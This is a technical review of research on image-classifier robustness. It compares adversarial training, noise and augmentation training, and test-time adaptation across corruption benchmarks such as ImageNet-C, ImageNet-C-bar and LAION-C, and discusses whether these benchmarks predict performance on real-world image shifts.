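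The average also depends on how many alterations of each kind the test contains. Laugros and colleagues found that networks trained on one type of noise also handled the others, and likewise for blur, so they kept only one of each. ImageNet-C has three types of noise and four of blur. If their noise score is counted three times, their blur score four times, and contrast and brightness once each, the average is 0.82 for the ordinary network and 0.91 for the PGD-trained one. Including fog, which this calculation leaves out, might well have reduced the gain.

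Laugros and colleagues also trained a network on all ten alterations and attacked it with FGSM. It scored 0.02, the same as the ordinary network. Rusak and colleagues did get a gain from noise training, but their attacks were much smaller. They used a budget of a quarter of a level on the 0-to-255 scale, while Laugros and colleagues used budgets of about 1 to 13 levels. At the larger budgets, ordinary networks fail on almost every image, and a small improvement may not show up.

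### Spatial frequency

Yin and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the frequencies in an image explain the mixed results. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies represent broad changes, such as a bright sky above a dark road, and high frequencies represent fine detail and differences between neighbouring pixels. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it obscures fine detail, which is weak in most photographs. Fog and reduced contrast mainly alter low frequencies.

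On this account, adversarial training and noise training make a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones. The network then does better when noise, compression or blur ruins the fine detail, but worse when fog or low contrast disturbs the low frequencies.

Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Adversarial training gives some of its worst results on fog and contrast in both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, as does noise training in CIFAR-10-C. Both ImageNet networks improved on pixelation, which removes fine detail.

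Defocus blur also removes fine detail, but adversarial training cut accuracy on it from 38.7% to 21.4% for the ResNet-50 and from 45.1% to 22.1% for the ResNet-152. Lower clean accuracy can't explain the whole drop, because the ordinary ResNet-50 keeps about half of its clean accuracy under defocus blur, while the adversarially trained one keeps only about 35%. Frequency seems to be a better guide to where adversarial training lowers accuracy most than to where it raises accuracy.

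### Smaller training budgets

Researchers may also have trained with perturbation budgets that were too large to help with common corruptions. Kireev and colleagues argued in 2021 that adversarial training is a strong method against these corruptions if the budget is well chosen. A network trained to resist large perturbations may learn to ignore useful detail, which lowers its accuracy on both clean and corrupted images.

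The ImageNet figures give this idea some support. In Rusak and colleagues' tests, adversarial training lowered the ResNet-50's clean accuracy from about 75% to 60.5%, and its ImageNet-C accuracy from about 39% to 29.1%. The ordinary network thus kept 52% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet-C, and the adversarially trained one kept 48%. If the adversarially trained network had kept 48% of a 75% clean accuracy, it would have scored about 36% on ImageNet-C. Lost clean accuracy could therefore account for roughly seven of the ten points lost on ImageNet-C, and training with a smaller perturbation budget might recover much of those seven points.

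A drop in clean accuracy can't explain the MNIST results, because adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by less than one point there. Rusak and colleagues did find that one MNIST network trained on small L2 perturbations lost only 2.8 points on MNIST-C, compared with 11.3 for Mądry and colleagues' network. But the two networks also differ in norm and architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the perturbation budget. A direct test would be to train one network at several budgets and report accuracy on each corruption type, since an improved average could hide a large loss on fog.

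### Attacks of an unfamiliar kind

Robustness gained from adversarial training may not carry over even to other attacks. In Laugros and colleagues' tests, a network trained on FGSM examples had a robustness score of 0.62 against new FGSM examples but only 0.27 against PGD, although both attacks used the same norm and range of budgets. The PGD-trained network scored 0.47 against FGSM and 0.42 against PGD.

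In 2019, Kaufmann and colleagues used attacks that don't limit the change to each pixel. For example, an attacker can use gradients to find the fog pattern or the stretching of the picture that does the most harm. Such attacks look like corruptions but search for the worst case, as other adversarial tests do. The researchers found that robustness to the usual small perturbations was a poor predictor of robustness to these unforeseen attacks.

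Other work that Rusak and colleagues review is mostly consistent with this. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for a simple classification task, robustness to L-infinity changes doesn't carry over to rotations and shifts, or vice versa. Kang and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training helped with elastic distortion and JPEG compression on 100 ImageNet classes. On the full ImageNet, Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-152 got slightly worse on both, while their ResNet-50 improved by 2.9 points on JPEG and hardly changed on elastic distortion.

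Zimmerli and colleagues tried a similar test with coloured geometric masks laid over photographs. They fine-tuned ResNet-50s for three epochs, with masks on half the training images. The networks learned to handle masks with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not masks with new colours.

### Larger models and more data

Scale might improve both kinds of robustness without any special training. Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the share of correctly classified images that each network got wrong after the images were altered, averaged over six kinds of alteration.

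This failure rate fell by about 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images, but networks trained on more data also tended to be larger. When the researchers separated the two factors, a tenfold increase in data lowered the failure rate by only 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in network size lowered it by 12.5 points. More data alone would therefore account for a drop of about two points across the whole range of training sets in the study.

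These comparisons are between existing networks, which also differ in design, training method and data quality. DINOv2, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, did slightly better than SigLIP networks trained on about 155 times as many images. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest adding gradient attacks in future work. Running these attacks on the same 36 networks would show whether those that perform best on images with fog and masks also make fewer errors on images that differ only slightly from clean ones.

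## Does a higher corruption score mean a model copes with new corruptions?

A classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-C can rise because it recognises objects better in general, because its training images resembled the test corruptions, or because it adjusts to each corruption during the test. Better general recognition should also help with untested corruptions, such as glare on a wet road. Similar training images help mainly with similar corruptions, and adjustment helps only if the classifier receives enough images with the same corruption. All three can produce the same score, so researchers have to change the corruptions, the training data or the order of the test images to tell them apart.

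### Two opposite results from training on noise

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. They then tested it on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. Its accuracy was at chance level, although the two kinds of noise look similar to people. Training on uniform noise didn't help with salt-and-pepper noise either.

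Two years later, Rusak and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on images with Gaussian or speckle noise. When the noise strength was well chosen, this simple method beat almost every earlier method for that network on ImageNet-C, which includes many corruptions that look nothing like noise.

Rusak and colleagues suggest that Geirhos and colleagues used far too much noise. For salt-and-pepper training, Geirhos and colleagues chose the share of pixels to replace from eight settings between 0 and 95%, so on average 44% of an image's pixels were replaced. A network trained on such images may learn to cope with that one kind of noise and little else. Rusak and colleagues instead tried several strengths and left half of the images in each training batch clean.

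The studies differ in other ways too. Geirhos and colleagues trained from random weights on only about a fifth of ImageNet's training images. Their uniform-noise images were also grey, with contrast reduced to 30%, so the noise may not have been their only unfamiliar feature.

Ford and colleagues' noise-trained Inception v3 also started from random weights, and nearly all its training images had some noise, yet its robustness carried over to shot and impulse noise. This kind of transfer therefore does not require a pretrained network or a large share of clean images. The strength and type of noise are more likely causes, but only a study that varied them one at a time could confirm this.

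### Measuring the similarity of augmentations and corruptions

A data augmentation can prepare a network for a test corruption even if the two have different names. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie demonstrate this in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one basic alteration, and overlaid several altered copies of each training image. None of the networks trained on motion blur, but those trained with geometric changes, such as shifts, did much better on it than a network trained on clean images. Overlaid shifted copies of a picture look like a blur. The networks trained with colour changes did no better on motion blur than the one trained on clean images.

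To measure such similarities, they first trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images with only the usual minor augmentation. The values in its last hidden layer, written f̂(x), serve as a description of image x. An alteration t is then described by how much it changes those values on average:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right]$$

Many corruptions and augmentations are random, so each produces a cloud of such descriptions. The minimal sample distance compares the average of the corruption's cloud with the nearest augmentation in a large sample A:

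$$d_{MSD}=\min_{a\in A}\left\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\right\|$$

Suppose each description is a single number, the corruption averages 10, and four sampled augmentations are at 0, 1, 2 and 9. The augmentations average 3, which is 7 away from the corruption, but the minimal sample distance is 1 because the closest augmentation is at 9. The real calculation used 100 images, 100 samples of each corruption and 100,000 samples of each augmentation scheme.

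Mintun and colleagues use the nearest sample because a few similar training images can be enough for a network to handle a corruption. They trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in the mixture fell, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error rate stayed low until the impulse noise was almost gone.

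They then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic alterations, five geometric and four involving colour. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between minimal sample distance and error was above 0.6, so networks whose training images came closer to a corruption tended to make fewer errors on it. Some of the matches are not obvious from their names. For example, solarising, which inverts bright pixels, is close to impulse noise because both scatter bright pixels over the picture. The measure worked poorly for brightness, perhaps because brightness already varies widely between ordinary photographs.

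### A test set of dissimilar corruptions

Mintun and colleagues used the same descriptions to build ImageNet-C-bar, usually written with a bar over the C. They programmed 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and patterns that hide parts of the picture, and selected the ten farthest from ImageNet-C. They measured distance between averages because they were comparing corruptions with other corruptions. They chose the severities so that an ordinarily trained network would make about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, and they fixed the selection procedure before looking at results for any augmentation method.

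An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error rate of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C-bar. The table shows how many percentage points each training method cut from those error rates.

| Training method | What it does to training images | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | Applies combinations of alterations chosen to improve clean accuracy | 3.1 | 2.0 |
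| Stylized-ImageNet | Repaints photographs in other styles | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | Adds noise to square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | Blends several altered copies | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise training (Rusak and colleagues) | Adds noise that a second network learns to make harmful | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | Alters an internal representation of the image | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | Combines the two | 17.1 | 9.4 |

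All the methods lost some of their advantage. Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of it, while AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half. A method that applies many different alterations is more likely to include one that resembles a new corruption. The results for DeepAugment and adversarial noise training come from networks released by their inventors, which were trained with different settings, so the comparison with the ordinary ResNet-50 is less exact.

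The average gain on ImageNet-C-bar can also come from very few corruptions. Adversarial noise training did worse than ordinary training on six of the ten corruptions, but it cut the error on blue-noise samples by almost 33 points. Without blue-noise samples and a checkerboard pattern, the error rates for AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would be 57.3% and 57.2%, about the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training.

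Blue-noise samples are a doubtful choice. Mintun and colleagues admit that they resemble impulse noise, even though the feature measure places the two far apart. They suspect the measure is sensitive to the colour of the affected pixels, which are dark in one corruption and bright in the other.

Networks whose robustness comes mainly from something other than augmentation did not consistently do worse on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C. A small vision transformer, which divides the image into patches, had an error rate of 44.5% on ImageNet-C and 41.1% on ImageNet-C-bar. A ResNeXt-101 trained on a very large set of loosely labelled images had error rates of 38.1% and 39.2%. For these networks, a better ImageNet-C score came with better results on dissimilar corruptions.

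Mintun and colleagues compare the problem to ordinary machine learning, with the augmentations as the training set and the corruptions as the test set. Both sets are tiny, since ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types and several augmentation methods combine only about ten basic alterations. They recommend holding back a separate group of corruptions for the final test, but warn that ImageNet-C's four extra validation types are too similar to the other 15 for this purpose.

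### Two recent methods on familiar and held-out corruptions

Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, rely on those four types. Their method transfers robustness from a teacher network to a student network. The teacher trains on a simpler dataset, such as CIFAR-10, with 15 corruption types from ImageNet-C. The student has already learned a harder one, such as CIFAR-100, and continues training on clean images only. Its loss combines two goals:

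$$\alpha\,L_{task}+(1-\alpha)\left(1-CKA\right)$$

The first term rewards correct labels. CKA (centred kernel alignment) is high when image pairs that are close together in the teacher's representation are also close in the student's. The weight α balances the two terms.

For a DenseNet-169 on CIFAR-100, average accuracy over clean images and the four held-out corruptions rose from 54.5% to 59.0%, while accuracy on clean images alone fell from 78.2% to 75.5%. Across three network designs, the method closed an average of 32.6% of the gap to a student trained directly on corrupted images, compared with 16.2% for the next best method.

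Two of the four held-out types, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, closely resemble the Gaussian noise, shot noise and defocus blur that the teacher had already trained on. The student trained only on clean images, but what the teacher had learned from corrupted ones still influenced it. Any ban on training with the test corruptions should therefore cover teachers too. Pogoncheff and Beyeler don't report the students' accuracy on the 15 types familiar to the teacher, which would show how much robustness the students lose when the corruptions change. Testing the students on ImageNet-C-bar would be a harder and more informative check.

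Yang and colleagues use ImageNet-C-bar. During the first stage of training, their method, Suppress and Diversify, finds the parts of a network that corruption disturbs least by comparing the early features of clean and altered images. The table shows mean corruption errors before and after adding the method.

| Network | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 |
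| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 |
| VGG-19 | 81.6 → 79.7 | 84.6 → 81.1 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 53.6 → 50.7 | 53.1 → 50.1 |

The full comparison covers 11 combinations of network and training method. On ImageNet-C, Suppress and Diversify improved all 11, by 3.7 points on average. On ImageNet-C-bar, it improved seven and made four slightly worse, for an average gain of 1.1 points.

Familiarity could explain part of this difference, because the images used to select features have altered contrast and added noise, and ImageNet-C includes a contrast corruption and three kinds of noise. But in tests with a ResNet-18, selecting features using images with only their low frequencies disturbed worked almost as well. It raised ImageNet-C accuracy from 32.9% to 34.8%, compared with 34.9% for contrast and noise. Random colour changes, which include contrast, raised it only to 33.2%.

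Some older methods in the same comparison helped at least as much on the dissimilar corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar as on ImageNet-C. Mixup, which trains on blends of two photographs and their labels, cut ResNet-50's mean corruption error by 5.0 points on ImageNet-C and by 8.0 on ImageNet-C-bar. AugMix cut it by 3.9 and 4.6 points respectively, although Mintun and colleagues had found that AugMix helped less on the dissimilar corruptions. The two studies trained their networks and summarised the errors differently, so neither result shows how AugMix behaves in general.

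### Adjusting to a corruption during the test

A network can also improve its score without any new training. Many networks, including ResNet-50, contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature z:

$$z'=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The network then applies a learned scale and offset. During training, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature over the current batch of images. During ordinary testing, the network uses values stored from training. Corruptions change the features, so the stored values may no longer match their actual mean and standard deviation.

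Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, but a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in fog. With the stored values, the feature's rescaled average on foggy images is −1 instead of 0, and later layers receive values that were rare in training. If the network recalculates μ and σ from a batch of foggy images, the rescaled average is 0 again and the standard deviation is 1. Recalculating them requires no labels and doesn't change the learned weights.

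Schneider and colleagues showed in 2020 that recalculating a network's batch normalization statistics from corrupted images can improve its accuracy on those images. Mintun and colleagues recalculated the statistics of a finished network from augmented images instead of training on them. Error still tended to be lower when the augmentations were more similar to the corruptions. Some of the benefit of training on similar images may therefore come from better-fitting statistics and not from anything the network learns about objects.

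The adjustment works best when the test supplies many images with the same corruption. Suppose noise gives the same feature a mean of 3. In a batch with equal numbers of foggy and noisy images, the mean is 2, just as in the clean training data. Recalculating the mean therefore changes nothing, and the feature's values remain too low for foggy images and too high for noisy ones. ImageNet-C suits the method because a tester who runs its settings one at a time gives the network 50,000 images in a row with the same corruption.

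Some systems do receive long runs of images with the same corruption, such as a roadside camera that may spend a whole morning in fog. A website that receives photographs from thousands of phones will get a different problem with almost every picture, so recalculating the statistics can't be expected to help it as much. Even for the roadside camera, the recalculated statistics would reflect vehicles as well as fog, because nearly all its pictures show vehicles, whereas an ImageNet-C batch normally contains many kinds of object.

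The choice of adjustment also strongly affects the score. Yang and colleagues ran eight methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5, presenting the corruptions one after another in batches of 64 images. Recalculating the batch statistics gave 31.5% accuracy, the lowest of the eight, and the best method reached 42.2%. These scores measure how well a network recovers after encountering a corruption. To measure how well it handles a corruption at first, a tester should report accuracy before any adjustment and also try a shuffled stream of corruptions.

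### Web images already contain the ImageNet-C corruptions

Researchers who train only on ImageNet can check which alterations they add, but this is much harder with images collected from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and compressed pictures. A network trained on such a collection may do well on ImageNet-C partly because its training images already included these corruptions. The paper also cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues from 2023 and 2024, which found that LAION-400M overlaps with test sets of unusual image styles as well.

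Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web, each at five levels.

| Distortion | Effect on the picture | Mildest setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photograph of similar average colour | 4-pixel tiles | 28-pixel tiles |
| Glitched | Moves random rectangles sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 rectangles, 8% of the width | 20 rectangles, 200% of the width |
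| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent strokes | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Covers it with 16-pixel squares cut from other photographs | 100 squares | 1,200 squares |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of alternate cells in a 14 by 14 grid | ±50 levels | ±150 to 255 levels |

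The description of the mosaic gives its settings as the number of tiles per side, but the settings table lists them as tile sizes. Only tile sizes make sense, because 4 is meant to be the easiest setting, and a picture made of 4 by 4 tiles would be the hardest to recognise.

LAION-C has 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair, with 273 ImageNet validation photographs in each. Each photograph appears with six distortions at five levels, for a total of 131,040 images. Li and colleagues removed photographs that showed objects from two classes. They chose the number of images so that a difference of three percentage points between two models would be statistically significant.

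The LAION-C paper tested 58 vision models, from older ResNets to large networks trained on web images. ImageNet-C no longer separates the best of these very well. Among nine models pretrained on a LAION collection of about two billion images, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10 on other common robustness sets. LAION-C also ranks models somewhat differently from ImageNet-C. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so roughly one pair of models in six changed order.

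### How the best models compare with people

Li and colleagues recruited 20 students and excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. Each of the other 19 classified 600 distorted images, for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, much longer than the 200 milliseconds in Geirhos and colleagues' earlier trials, and then had two seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. The practice images had other distortions, so that the students couldn't get used to the test distortions beforehand.

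The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five levels. The best model for each distortion is the one with the highest accuracy among the 18 for which Li and colleagues give detailed results.

| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 | 96.8 |
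| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 | 67.4 |

The best models clearly beat people on the luminance checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers, and roughly matched the best person on glitched images and vertical lines. The best person beat them on mosaics, and people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. A ResNet-50 averaged 19.9% over the six distortions, compared with 47.0% for the average person and 67.5% for the top model, EVA-G.

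The comparison with the best person is rough. Each observer saw only two of the distortions, so about six people were tested on each distortion, and each of them classified 300 images. At 50% accuracy, a single person's score is uncertain by nearly six points either way. The gaps of three points or less could easily be due to chance, but the 40-point gap on geometric shapes could not.

The last column comes from a test of whether the images still contain usable information. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the six distortions, which raised its average accuracy from 57% to 88%. But it got only 14.3% right at the strongest level of stickers, so little usable information may remain in those images. The breakdown by level also implies that the original network averaged about 12% on geometric shapes and 45% on stickers,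 whereas the main results list 64.4% and 24.6%.

Fine-tuning helped so much that LAION-C would lose its value if the models it tests had trained on its distortions. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on it except for analysis.

High accuracy on the covered pictures doesn't always mean that a model recognised the object. Even the mildest setting hides about 62% of the object with shapes or 66% with stickers, and the strongest hides more than 90%. Li and colleagues suspect that the models use the visible background, such as a patch of water that may suggest a boat. People and models also still made different mistakes, and their error consistency, or agreement beyond chance, reached only about 0.4.

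Familiarity may even have helped on some of the new distortions. Li and colleagues suggest that the EVA models cope well with covered objects because they were trained with masked image modelling, which hides parts of an image and has the network fill them in. Stickers and shapes also hide parts of an image. But the larger version of BEiT-v2, which was also trained this way, scored 43.8% on stickers, more than most models, and only 11.8% on geometric shapes.

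The multimodal models in the study, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 54.1% and 50.2%, close to the best person's 55.2%. Both models date from 2024, so current systems may score differently.

### Is a harder test necessarily a newer one?

Li and colleagues offer two more arguments that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. One uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which summarises the features of each image collection by their mean m and covariance Σ, and then compares the summaries:

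$$FID=\|m_1-m_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

With features from a CLIP network, the distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

These figures show that LAION-C looks less like the web collection as a whole, but the collection could still contain similar pictures. If one web image in ten thousand were a photographic mosaic, the averages would barely change, but LAION-400M would contain 40,000 mosaics. Mintun and colleagues' experiment with impulse noise suggests that a small share of similar images can be enough to learn from, so searching for the nearest matches would be a better test than comparing averages. Part of the distance of 40 may also come from ImageNet and LAION containing different kinds of photograph, rather than from corruption. Measuring the distance between LAION and clean ImageNet images would show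 how much.

The other argument, that the models do much worse on LAION-C, does not by itself show that its distortions are new to them. A distortion can be hard simply because it removes information. A solid grey rectangle is the hardest image to classify, but it is not unusual. Li and colleagues also set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision transformer would be reduced to guessing. The test would therefore have been hard for any model, whatever its training images contained.

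Several of the highest scores on LAION-C belong to networks pretrained on web images, and a large one averaged 57.3%. This also suggests that familiarity isn't the main reason for high scores, since web-trained networks should lose their lead on new corruptions if they did well on ImageNet-C only because their training data included its corruptions. Size and design matter too. A medium-sized vision transformer pretrained on LAION averaged 36.4%, while one of similar size trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, averaged 47.1%. The two divide images into patches of different sizes, which may account for some of the difference.

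So web-trained models may owe part of their ImageNet-C scores to having seen similar corruptions in training and still be much better than older networks at handling unfamiliar ones. To measure how much familiarity contributes, researchers could remove pictures that resemble the test corruptions from the training data, retrain the network and measure how far its accuracy falls. They could avoid retraining by using the calibration method from ImageNet-C-bar, adjusting the new distortions until a network trained only on clean ImageNet photographs had the same accuracy on them as on ImageNet-C. If web-trained networks then lost more accuracy on the new distortions than on the old ones, extra difficulty would be a much less likely explanation.

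## Do these test sets predict performance on real images and in deployed systems?

A company choosing between two classifiers for a roadside camera may have their ImageNet-C scores but no labelled photographs from the roadside. The scores help only if classifiers that do well on edited images also do well on real ones. Several groups have tested this by running the same networks on both kinds of image, and they reached different conclusions, partly because they measured robustness differently.

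### Accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts

More accurate classifiers tend to do better on almost any test set. In an example from Taori and colleagues, model A's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a shifted one, while model B's falls from 90% to 76%. B classifies more of the shifted images correctly, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for A.

To separate robustness from general accuracy, they define effective robustness:

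$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy typical of ordinary models with the same standard accuracy. It comes from fitting a straight line through the results of ordinary models after converting each accuracy a to ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

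Suppose the line predicts 63.5% accuracy on new photographs for an ordinary network with 76% clean accuracy, and 56% for one with 70%. A researcher retrains the 76% network with a new method, and its accuracy falls to 70% on clean images and 60% on the new photographs. Its effective robustness is 60 − 56 = 4 points, but its accuracy on the new photographs was 63.5% before retraining, so the method has made it worse in practice. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes (here 60 − 63.5 = −3.5 points), and a useful method should raise both measures.

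### 204 models and little carry-over

Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They count 78 ordinary models, 86 with some robustness method and 30 trained on much more data, which add up to only 194. The synthetic tests included 38 corruptions, restyled images and PGD attacks. The seven natural tests were ImageNetV2 (Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test set), ObjectNet (household objects at odd angles and in odd places), ImageNet-A, and two video collections, each scored once on single frames and once on the worst nearby frame.

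Ordinary models' clean accuracy predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Few robustness methods gave a model effective robustness, meaning higher accuracy on ImageNetV2 than its clean accuracy predicted. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the clearest exceptions had trained on far more data, but even their gains were small. More data didn't always help: a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

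Adversarial training helped on the worst-frame video tests by one measure. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other, and they changed their answers less from frame to frame. But for ResNet-50s, average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, meaning that an ordinary ResNet-50 still got more of the worst frames right.

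They then compared each non-standard model's effective robustness on synthetic images with its effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for attacks. Effective robustness to corruptions therefore accounts for only about 6% of the variation between models in effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which makes it a poor predictor.

There may have been little to predict on ImageNetV2, however. If most models sit close to the line, chance accounts for much of their distance from it, and no test could correlate strongly with that distance. ImageNetV2 also contains ordinary, undamaged photographs, so there is no obvious reason why tolerance of noise or fog should help. But Taori and colleagues report similar conclusions for their other natural tests, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

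Among single corruptions, brightness and Gaussian blur predicted performance on new photographs better than most. But models trained on brightened or blurred images gained no substantial effective robustness on those photographs.

### Photographs that are really blurry

A fairer way to test synthetic blur is to compare it with real blur. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. They compared error rates on these photographs with those on ImageNet-C's four blur types. The table shows some of their results for a ResNet-50, in per cent.

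| Training | Clean images | Synthetic blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| Adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |

The networks rank in nearly the same order in both blur columns. DeepAugment with AugMix comes first in both, and better general accuracy can't explain its lead because its clean error is slightly higher than the ordinary network's.

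However, DeepAugment with AugMix reduces error by 20 percentage points on synthetic blur but only 7 on real blur, so the synthetic result overestimates the real improvement almost threefold. With 1,000 photographs, each real-blur error rate is also uncertain by about three points either way, and the differences among AugMix, DeepAugment and pretraining are too small to rank them.

Results on 1,000 blurry photographs show that synthetic blur can identify a network that handles real blur better. They are not enough to support Hendrycks and colleagues' broader claim that ImageNet-C is a "controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness".

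### Paintings, shopfronts and clothes

Hendrycks and colleagues also built ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of them. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix reduced this to 53.2%, while the error on ordinary photographs of the same classes hardly changed, from 7.9% to 8.0%. Training on edited images therefore helped on pictures that had not been edited for the test.

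In the published version of their study, Taori and colleagues also found that DeepAugment with AugMix improved robustness on ImageNet-R, with an effective robustness of 11.2 points. An adversarially trained network with denoising layers had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative gain of 5.7. But Hendrycks and colleagues tested another adversarially trained network that had a higher error rate on ImageNet-R than the ordinary ResNet-50, 68.6% against 63.9%. This network would seem more robust if judged only by the gap between its error rates on ordinary photographs and on renditions, which was 43.5 points, compared with 56.0 for the ResNet-50.

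Training on a billion Instagram images cut a large network's error on ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions such as drawings and paintings, from 57.5% to 24.2%. Instagram has many such images, whereas ImageNet's makers tried to exclude them. For the Instagram-trained network, the test images may therefore have differed little in style from its training images.

Augmentation helped very little on two other collections. One contains shopfronts from Google Street View. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on its images from North America, then tested them on images from a different camera, year or country.

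| Training | Same conditions | Older camera | 2017 | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2 | 28.6 | 27.7 | 56.7 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 59.1 |
| AugMix | 26.6 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 55.4 |

Testing on images from an older camera raised the ordinary network's error rate by 1.4 percentage points, while testing on images from France doubled it. A French pharmacy can look quite unlike an American one, and training on blurred or recoloured images doesn't prepare a network for that difference. When the size, angle and visibility of garments changed in photographs of clothes, no method did much better than its accuracy under the training conditions would predict.

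These results conflict less than the two groups' conclusions do. Training on synthetically damaged images helped with real blur and unusual textures, but did little for new places, new viewpoints or a rebuilt set of ordinary photographs. A company can judge whether corruption scores are relevant by considering how images at its own site will differ from its training images. The scores are relevant if the lens will get dirty, but mostly not if the company is expanding to a new country.

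### Choosing corruptions that predict better

ImageNet-C's average weights noise and blur heavily. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) asked whether a different selection of corruptions would better predict robustness to natural shifts. They started with 40 corruptions and measured how much training on one improves robustness to another.

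Let R be a network's accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. Network m₁ trains on corruption c₁, network m₂ trains on c₂, and network s trains only on clean images. The overlap between the corruptions is

$$O=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{s}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{s}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{s}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{s}}\right)\right\}$$

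Each fraction is the benefit of training on the other corruption divided by the benefit of training on the tested one. If training on motion blur helps with defocus blur 60% as much as training on defocus blur does, and the reverse figure is 40%, the overlap is 0.5.

A clustering program then sorted the 40 corruptions into six groups by their overlaps. Five of the groups are spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, and the sixth is a mixture. To check the groups, Laugros and colleagues ran 21 networks on all 40 corruptions. The networks' accuracy losses on two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when both came from the same group and 0.10 when they came from different groups.

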